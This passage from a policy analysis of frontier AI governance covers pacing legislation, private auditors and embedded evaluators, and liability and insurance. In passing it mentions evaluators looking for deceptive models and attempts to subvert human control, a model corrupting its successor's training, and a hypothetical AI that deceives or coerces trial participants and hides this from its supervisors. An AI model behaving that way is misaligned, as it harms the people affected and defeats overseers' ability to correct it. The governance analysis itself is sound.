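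The framework also offers several ways to prevent officials from abusing this power. One would require the agency to go to court for every remedy. Another would let it act only on the four listed faults, not on its own assessment of the risk.

These limits make the comparison with aviation loose. An aircraft maker has to prove that a new design is safe, and get it certified by the FAA, before selling it to airlines for passenger service. Under the more cautious versions of Anthropic's framework, a model can go on sale unless the agency finds a fault. If the evaluator missed a danger that the agency's own staff had noticed, the agency might still have to allow the release. This arrangement is more like recalling a defective car than certifying a plane. Still, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously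 considering at the time.

OpenAI also called for government to take charge that month, arguing in a report that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules, and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). This principle leaves open what the rules should be. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research group, examined the framework OpenAI published in June and found that it gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. Most of what such a system needs does not exist yet, and policymakers would have to build much of it.

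### Five principles and a speed limit

Amodei's second pacing essay, published on 30 November, asks for more than the June plan did. It sets out five principles for legislation:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess every new frontier model when it starts training it and when it starts using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test the models. The government could block a release and could also block training or internal use.
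3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, as Anthropic has already chosen to do.
4. **A speed limit on AI-driven AI research.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later models.
5. **Pacing.** An agency could stop the training or release of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

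The biggest change since June is that governments would also have power over unreleased models. Parekh (2026) concludes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train a model. The power would extend this far because a developer can lose control of an unreleased model, or thieves can steal it, and a rule about releases would then come too late.

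The third principle addresses a criticism of Amodei's September essay, which compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. Evaluators invited by a company have no such backing, but evaluators required by law would, as long as the government acted on their findings.

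The speed limit is the newest idea. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones. Amodei regards this as a spectrum, ranging from routine jobs such as filtering data, which companies have long used AI for, to a model building its successor without any human involvement or understanding. He suggests that companies initially wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a model before using it to improve its successors. An agency could lengthen the wait, and companies could still sell the model in the meantime.

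The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the full automation of AI research would come about two months later if every improvement in a model triggered the wait from January 2027 (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The automation of nearly all white-collar work would come about three and a half to five months later. These are medians of very wide ranges. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. Lifland welcomes both waits but thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead over China, and that domestic law alone would therefore not be enough.

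Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about the fifth principle. In September, Amodei suggested pacing AI development either by limiting the computing power that companies devote to improving capabilities or by blocking models that pass capability thresholds without adequate safeguards. He now prefers the thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland prefers the limit on computing. An inspector can more easily measure how much computing a company uses for research than judge whether its safeguards match its models' abilities, but the limit would slow a careful company as much as a careless one.

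SB 27, a California bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December, would limit the pace of frontier AI research. It would cap the share of computing that the largest developers may use for this research and make them wait before using a new model in it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who explain the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*, advised one of its sponsors and hope it will pass. An inspector enforcing the wait would have to distinguish research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer, although the same engineers may do both with the same tools.

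### Whether officials know enough and can act in time

Amodei accepts Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that their rules can therefore be both burdensome and ineffective. The problem is worse for AI than for aircraft, because the FAA can draw on decades of crash investigations and established testing methods. Lifland thinks disputed judgement calls about whether to block a model are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so young. He still supports the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's safety against their own profits.

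That reply is persuasive up to a point. The developer's staff know more than any official, but they also have more to gain from a favourable answer, and outsiders can't check the answer they give. Government can narrow the gap in knowledge, by hiring specialists or licensing private evaluators, more easily than it can remove the company's interest in the result. But arbitrary government decisions are a real danger. The Trump administration restricted new models in mid-2026 with few published rules, which may be why Amodei wants a defined administrative process instead of "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

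Speed is a harder problem. Amodei describes legislators as very slow and worries that even the actions officials were starting to take in June were at least a year behind the technology. A slow law can also be out of date by the time it takes effect. Lawfare warned that many bills treat AI as a static technology, and that their definitions may not fit future models. For example, a law with a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss an equally dangerous model if better methods let a developer build it with a tenth of the computing. Anthropic's framework acknowledges this problem and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities, with a review at least once a year.

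The usual remedy is for a legislature to set the aim and leave the details to an agency, as New York has done. An agency can revise a rule in months, but the more discretion it has, the more a company gains by influencing it. Legislators who worry more about regulatory capture than about delay will therefore want to write more of the details into the statute.

### Who can afford to comply

Many compliance costs are fixed, so they tend to favour large companies. If a set of tests and reports cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but 0.02% at one with $50 billion. Axios expected the June plan to provoke accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

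Legislators have responded by exempting smaller companies from the heaviest duties. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the RAISE Act has two tiers of duties and reserves the more demanding one for large frontier developers. This answers most of the objection for ordinary start-ups, which do not train frontier models, but less of it for a company just above the threshold that is trying to catch up with the leaders.

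The exemption also leaves a gap, because a well-funded company can train a dangerous model before it has much revenue. This matters because restraint is close to a weakest-link good, meaning that the least restrained developer largely determines how well everyone is protected. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in annual research spending would cover such a company, and the European law avoids the problem because its coverage depends on the model instead of the firm's income.

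### Congress and the states

Companies also complain that fifty states could write fifty different laws. So far the differences are modest, because New York amended its law to resemble California's. A company that can report an incident within 72 hours can also meet a 15-day deadline, though it still has to check two definitions of an incident. A state law can also affect developers based elsewhere, since no frontier developer is likely to give up its customers in California. The complaint will become stronger if one state limits computing power and another imposes a different waiting period.

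The proposed solution is federal pre-emption, under which a law passed by Congress overrides state laws on the same subject. Its effect depends on what replaces the state laws. If state laws imposed an expected penalty of 2 for haste and a federal law replaced it with 0.5, the developers in the payoff table would go back to being hasty, and everyone would be worse off even though the rules were uniform.

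In 2025, supporters of pre-emption tried to block state AI laws without passing any federal rules in their place, and Amodei publicly opposed the attempt. President Trump then issued an executive order to limit state AI laws, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration would have to persuade a court or Congress to block the law.

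Amodei now argues that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), with states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic's June framework was already close to this. It would allow pre-emption of state law only if Congress matched or exceeded the framework's strongest measures, and then only for the specific functions Congress had taken over. A federal bill that Anthropic drafted, and that later leaked, would have pre-empted more. On 7 December Amodei admitted that its pre-emption clause was too broad and that the company should not have presented the text as a complete bill, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, would accept pre-emption for everyday matters such as content labels and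 deepfakes, but would leave states almost entirely free to regulate frontier models.

The November elections improved the prospects for a federal law. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. Amodei's version may not be the basis for it, since Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic. Any bill also needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto, and he promised in September that the government would not limit AI development. He might sign a law that gave him pre-emption in exchange for some binding safety rules, but it would have to override the state laws that many supporters of regulation most want to keep.

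## Private inspectors and auditors under public supervision

Officials often know less about frontier AI than the companies they oversee, and legislatures change rules slowly. One response is for government to decide how safe the companies must be and for specialised private bodies to check whether each company meets that standard. These bodies can pay the salaries that AI engineers expect, and they can change a test in a week. But it is hard to ensure that they work for the public when the companies choose and pay them.

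### How a regulatory market works

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, one of the researchers behind the five conditions for cooperation, worked out this idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A regulatory market is a system in which government sets required outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to supervise companies. It has five steps:

1. Government sets the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, but does not specify how to achieve them.
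2. Government licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits.
3. Each AI company chooses one of them and pays for its services.
4. The private regulator supervises the company by its own methods, which might include monitoring hardware, risk assessment tools or a complaints procedure.
5. Government checks the results. A regulator whose clients miss the outcomes can lose its licence, and all its customers with it.

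The private regulators compete on cost and convenience. They are not supposed to compete on how well they achieve the public's goals, because every licensed regulator must achieve them. A regulator that finds a cheaper way to prevent the same number of accidents therefore wins customers, whereas a government inspectorate would have little reason to look for one.

A later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), adds that private regulators could adapt their services to the outcomes each country requires, so governments would not have to agree on one set of rules. It also notes that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, came to favour a market in AI testing companies after long arguing that industry should regulate itself. It concedes that the model will not suit every circumstance.

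This approach may not suit catastrophic risk, because the fifth step requires outcomes that officials can measure. Suppose a government wants each developer to have at most a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a lax regulator lets its client run a 1% risk. That client still has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, so officials would learn very little from its clean record. Car crashes are common enough to count, but for rare disasters officials would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise that private regulators were supposed to supply.

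### California's independent verification organisations

California's SB 813 began in February 2025 as something close to a regulatory market. According to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*, the first draft would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to set safety standards and certify AI models. Certification could have given developers some protection in court if a model caused harm, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. That protection would have been a selective incentive to submit to inspection.

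By January 2026 the draft bill called these bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs) and placed them under a new state commission on AI safety. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of oversight, as the bill's sponsor. The Senate approved a much weaker version by 37 votes to 0, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September.

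The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains neither the commission nor the protection in court. It gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. The grounds the agency must consider include false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. IVOs must report on their methods and funding every year. They may redact these reports but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

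No company has to hire an IVO. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives companies only a weak reason to pay for one. The audits may also be narrower than the bill's supporters first intended. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but the final definition covers only the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

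California will therefore vouch for auditors' expertise without setting the outcomes they must secure or guaranteeing them customers. Illinois created demand for audits by making them mandatory every year, and a developer might well choose a California-approved auditor to do them.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

California's law lets an IVO accept the market rate from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This stops a company from buying a favourable report outright, but the company can still choose an auditor that is unlikely to find problems.

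Suppose a developer is about to release a model with a serious flaw. If an auditor finds the flaw, the release will slip by a month and the developer will lose $40 million. Three licensed auditors each charge $1 million, whatever they find.

| Auditor | Chance of finding the flaw | Expected loss from delay | Expected loss plus fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | $36 million | $37 million |
| Average | 50% | $20 million | $21 million |
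| Lenient | 10% | $4 million | $5 million |

The developer saves $32 million on average by choosing the lenient auditor over the strict one. Nobody has paid a bribe, and the developer may sincerely think the lenient auditor is the most reasonable of the three. The strict auditor loses the business and has a reason to inspect less thoroughly next time.

The threat of losing a licence discourages auditors from writing lenient reports, but only if the chance of getting caught is high enough. If a lenient report keeps a client worth $2 million in future profit, and the licence is worth $20 million, leniency pays whenever the chance of losing the licence over it is below 10%.

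### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

From 1996, factories with high potential to pollute in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, had to file a yearly audit by a certified firm, which the factory chose and paid. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports. Yet factories that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

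Working with the state regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 factories. They randomly selected about half of them for new rules that lasted two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
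- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of the audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because they would attract less attention from the regulator than much lower ones. The new rules made a false report of this kind 80% less likely, a drop of 23 percentage points. The factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

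Some firms audited factories under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. The improvement therefore came mainly from the incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, they could not measure what each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Re-checks do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to get hired, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

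California's SB 813 resembles Gujarat's old rules more than its new ones. Under both SB 813 and the old rules, the company may choose and pay its auditor, and the state can remove an auditor that misbehaves. SB 813 bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but the developer in the example above had no need to pay that way.

### Evaluators inside the company

Even an honest audit can come too late if the auditor sees only a finished model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company before its release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The company's ability to notice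 such harm depends on its monitors and procedures, which outsiders cannot examine by testing the model alone.

Embedded evaluators would work inside the company during development. When Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them in September, he wanted them to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. They would permanently have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

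Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent. American examiners do work continuously at the largest banks, but they are public employees. A bank cannot choose them, send them away or lawfully refuse them its records. Even these powers do not guarantee results. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough.

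Evaluators who enter a company by invitation need other protections. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company, no payment that depends on their findings, and funding that would continue after an unfavourable report. They also want redactions to be temporary and to protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, a detailed public report at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

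Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These agreements give limited access. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". METR can set its own priorities, but its first alignment assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward).

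Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which calls for independent audits, and did not mention the pledge. Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may explain how these limits affect its conclusions.

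Goodfire's position is more awkward. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but Goodfire may find it harder to be impartial about a company that could one day make an offer that large.

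Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluation in September. Their companies do not seem to have announced similar agreements by early December.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most informative case so far is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began work at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, and finished on 29 October. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed some 15 employees and examined internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems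 or unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The main evidence was an index of test scores, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

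METR was able to correct the public record because it read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI had produced a large speed-up, but not yet a doubling. The private version stated this with less certainty, giving a central estimate just below 2 and adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

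The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Nobody outside the company could have compared the two versions of the report.

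But readers cannot check METR's own conclusion in the same way. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would work against pacing, but a company could use it to hide almost anything about its research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which the companies made almost no redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions.

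A government agency or a second evaluator could read the full evidence and confirm that the redactions hid nothing misleading. But that would not have replaced a planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which the company dropped midway through the study. Inspectors would need to make that check if a law or agreement limited the computing power companies could use for capabilities.

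METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. It also does not depend on any one company for money, as it raised funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, according to METR's *Updates*. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

This removes the fee, but the company still chooses its inspector. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and evaluators depend on that access. Experience so far is mildly reassuring. In May, METR (2026) publicly found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic still admitted METR's team in August.

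### Bringing Gujarat's safeguards to AI

The AI arrangements include some of the Gujarat safeguards, but none of them takes the choice of inspector away from the company.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Who re-checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings |
| Regulatory market | The company, from licensed bodies | The company | Government, by checking outcomes |
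| California's SB 813 | The company | The company may pay, but not by result | Nobody routinely |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | The company | Anyone, but not by result | Other evaluators, if the company admits several |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's funders | No second outside evaluator |

A legislature could close this gap fairly easily by having an agency assign evaluators to developers and pay the evaluators from a common fund. An insurer that inspects its own clients is different because it loses money if it overlooks a danger.

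The lesson about incentives should carry over well, because a developer has the same reason as a factory to prefer a lenient inspector, and far more money at stake. Re-checking will be harder than in Gujarat, where the auditor and the engineers measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods. Two AI evaluators can run the same test on a saved copy of a model, but they may honestly disagree about whether a strange result is evidence of deception. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by the economist David Rahman that could help, in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An agency could have a developer plant a known flaw in a test model and see which evaluators detect it.

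Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of competent inspectors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and their work was broadly interchangeable. Few organisations can assess a frontier model, and they specialise. Goodfire, for instance, studies the inner workings of models, while Apollo looks for attempts to subvert human control. There are also few developers to inspect, so an evaluator that offends one loses much of its possible work. This makes central funding more important than it was in Gujarat.

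The factories also had reason to fear an accurate report. The regulator could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity. It kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, and those factories reduced their pollution most. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development. At present, a developer that receives a bad report from its evaluators can usually carry on unless its managers, its customers or a government decide otherwise.

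## Sharing the cost: liability, insurance and levies

A developer has more reason to act on an inspector's findings if ignoring them could cost it money. A court can make the developer pay after an accident, an insurer can charge it a premium beforehand, and a government can collect a levy from every developer whether or not anything goes wrong. All three also make developers bear costs that now fall largely on accident victims and on the donors who fund evaluators such as METR.

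### Negligence, strict liability and shared blame

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of doing $500 million of damage to strangers, and a $2 million safeguard would remove the risk. A developer that never pays for such damage saves $2 million by skipping the safeguard, but one that must pay for all the damage would lose $5 million on average, so it buys the safeguard. Liability makes the externality a cost to the developer, even if no official knows that the safeguard exists.

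Under negligence, the usual American liability rule, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that reasonable care would have prevented the injury. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks this is too lenient on AI companies. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares them to a driver who hits somebody with a large SUV. The court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a big car. A developer that ran the standard tests would probably escape liability if someone got around its safeguards and used the model for a massive scam.

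However, following common practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, on which the crews would have heard storm warnings. The court did so even though radios were not yet standard equipment. A court could similarly find the whole AI industry careless.

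Strict liability makes people pay for the harm their activities cause, even if they were careful. It applies, for example, to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Weil wants courts or legislatures to extend it to powerful, poorly understood AI systems. His best argument is that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so a developer that does everything its rivals do may still be doing too little. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for better safeguards.

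Joint and several liability lets a victim collect full damages from any one of the parties responsible for a harm. Suppose a hospital's AI agent orders the wrong dose, causing $10 million of harm, and a court finds the model's developer 70% responsible and the start-up that built the agent on that model 30% responsible. If each owes only its own share and the start-up is bankrupt, the patient gets $7 million. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect all $10 million from the developer, which must try to recover $3 million from the start-up. The developer therefore has a reason to check who builds on its models, though it may also refuse to serve small companies.

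Today's contracts mostly push the cost onto customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at what that customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. An injured person outside the contract can still sue OpenAI, but if they sue the customer instead, the cap leaves the customer with most of the bill.

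### When the harm is bigger than the company

A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can lose only $100 billion, so lawyers call it judgment-proof. If the risk of that harm is 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion but the company's own expected loss is $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the public would be $8 billion better off. It would also gain nothing from a safeguard that reduced the possible harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion, because either amount of harm would bankrupt it.

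An AI disaster could cost more than a trillion dollars. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone, and an AI-assisted biological attack might do similar damage. Joint and several liability would not help much. Even if five companies of this size shared the blame for a trillion-dollar disaster, together they could pay for only half of it. Courts can make defendants pay only for harm up to a certain size, and in a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil estimates that the rule raises that limit by less than a factor of ten.

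Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would solve this by collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. That is an expected harm of $2 billion, which is divided among the hundred victims as punitive damages of $20 million each.

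Courts would impose punitive damages after near misses because, after a catastrophe, there might be no solvent company to sue and perhaps no working court. This approach works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose courts can collect at most $10 billion for each near miss. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for a harm of $10 trillion, but with ten they could account for only $100 billion.

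American law does not yet allow this. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to let them be many times larger than compensation. In Weil's example they are 200 times as large. He would prefer legislatures to change the rules in advance, since developers will be more careful only if they know what they might owe.

Weil's rule is meant for cases like the break-in at Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei saw it as a warning of something far worse, and under the rule a court could have charged OpenAI for part of that larger danger. The jury would first have had to estimate how large the danger was. A 0.2% risk of a trillion-dollar catastrophe is an expected loss of $2 billion, a 0.02% risk is one of $200 million, and no existing test can reliably tell the two risks apart. Weil correctly replies that regulators must estimate the same risks before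 they have seen how a system fails. But a regulator can act on a rough ranking, for example by ordering more tests for the models that look most dangerous, while a court needs a dollar amount.

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) see a useful but secondary role for lawsuits. Weil, replying to them, says they would use liability to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, and that they worry strict liability might hinder innovation. He argues that developers would hold back only when the risks exceed the benefits. This is too simple, because a developer might pay for all the harm its model does but capture only part of the good, and so release too little. Weil would use subsidies to correct this.

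Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, has since gone further, calling liability "actively perverse" in some important respects. Society relies heavily on developers to discover the dangers of their own models, but a company that looks hard for dangers may create evidence for future plaintiffs. A developer could also train away the small, embarrassing failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil acknowledges this risk and would award punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. That limit is sensible, but it would require the jury to estimate a second quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

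### How the nuclear industry pays for accidents

Insurance replaces an uncertain and possibly ruinous loss with a regular premium. It can make customers less careful, because the insurer will pay for their accidents (moral hazard). But an insurer has a financial interest in preventing accidents. The Institute for Law & AI explains that an insurer that reduces its customers' risks can offer lower premiums and win business, and once it has sold a policy, it keeps whatever it saves by preventing claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance is most likely to reduce harm overall when the danger is a catastrophe that would harm bystanders, because ordinary market pressure does the least to prevent such accidents.

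Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring such catastrophes. In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, and companies would not build reactors without that cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and later amendments added a layer of insurance that the industry provides for itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts.

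| Damage to the public | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second layer | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares per reactor | $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge on the second layer | The same owners | Another 5%, which brings the overall total to about $16.3 billion |
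| Anything more | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No fixed amount |

Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident uses up the first. If an accident did $5 billion of damage, the plant's insurer would pay $500 million and the owners would then owe about $47 million for each reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe $474 million even if its own plants had run safely. To avoid bankrupting owners, the law limits the charge to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so victims might have to wait two years for the full amount. In exchange for the cap, owners take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

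The second layer gives every operator a financial stake in the safety of the others, which may be one reason they inspect one another's plants. But the stake is smaller than it looks. If an accident that used up the whole layer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected charge would be about $166,000 per reactor. By comparison, the average premium for the first layer at a single-reactor site is about $1.1 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Operators probably worry more that a serious accident anywhere would turn the public against nuclear power.

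Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not have to insure against damage above it. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. For a similar American accident, with three reactors failing at one site, the cap would be $47.8 billion, because the second layer would apply once for each reactor. Victims would have to ask Congress to cover any damage above that amount.

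Supporters answer that victims have a guaranteed source of money and that taxpayers have paid little. No accident has yet gone beyond the first layer. Insurers paid about $71 million over Three Mile Island, and Trout and colleagues note that the system has earned the government a modest net income. This does not settle the argument, because the subsidy would cost money only after a disaster large enough to trigger it, and none has happened yet.

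Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI. Nuclear liability law can concentrate on compensating victims because regulators know how to make a plant safe. Nobody can write rules that would make a very powerful AI system safe, so he wants developers to keep bearing the risk of catastrophe, which gives them a reason to prevent it. A cap on liability would excuse them by law from paying part of the damages, much as a company is judgment-proof when it has $100 billion and owes $1 trillion.

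Insurers would also find an AI accident harder to define than a nuclear one. A reactor has a known location and operator, whereas an AI disaster might involve a developer, a company that adapted the model and a criminal who misused it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

The second layer, however, might work better for AI than for nuclear power. Five developers that promised $15 billion between them would each owe up to $3 billion, about 19 times the charge per reactor, so they would have much more reason to watch one another. Olson's argument about small groups suggests that they might do it.

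### Insurers back away from AI

Most companies' ordinary insurance policies do not mention AI, so they cover it by default. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* cites research by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that found more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in this "silent" cover. Insurers have not charged for most of this risk, and many have not noticed it.

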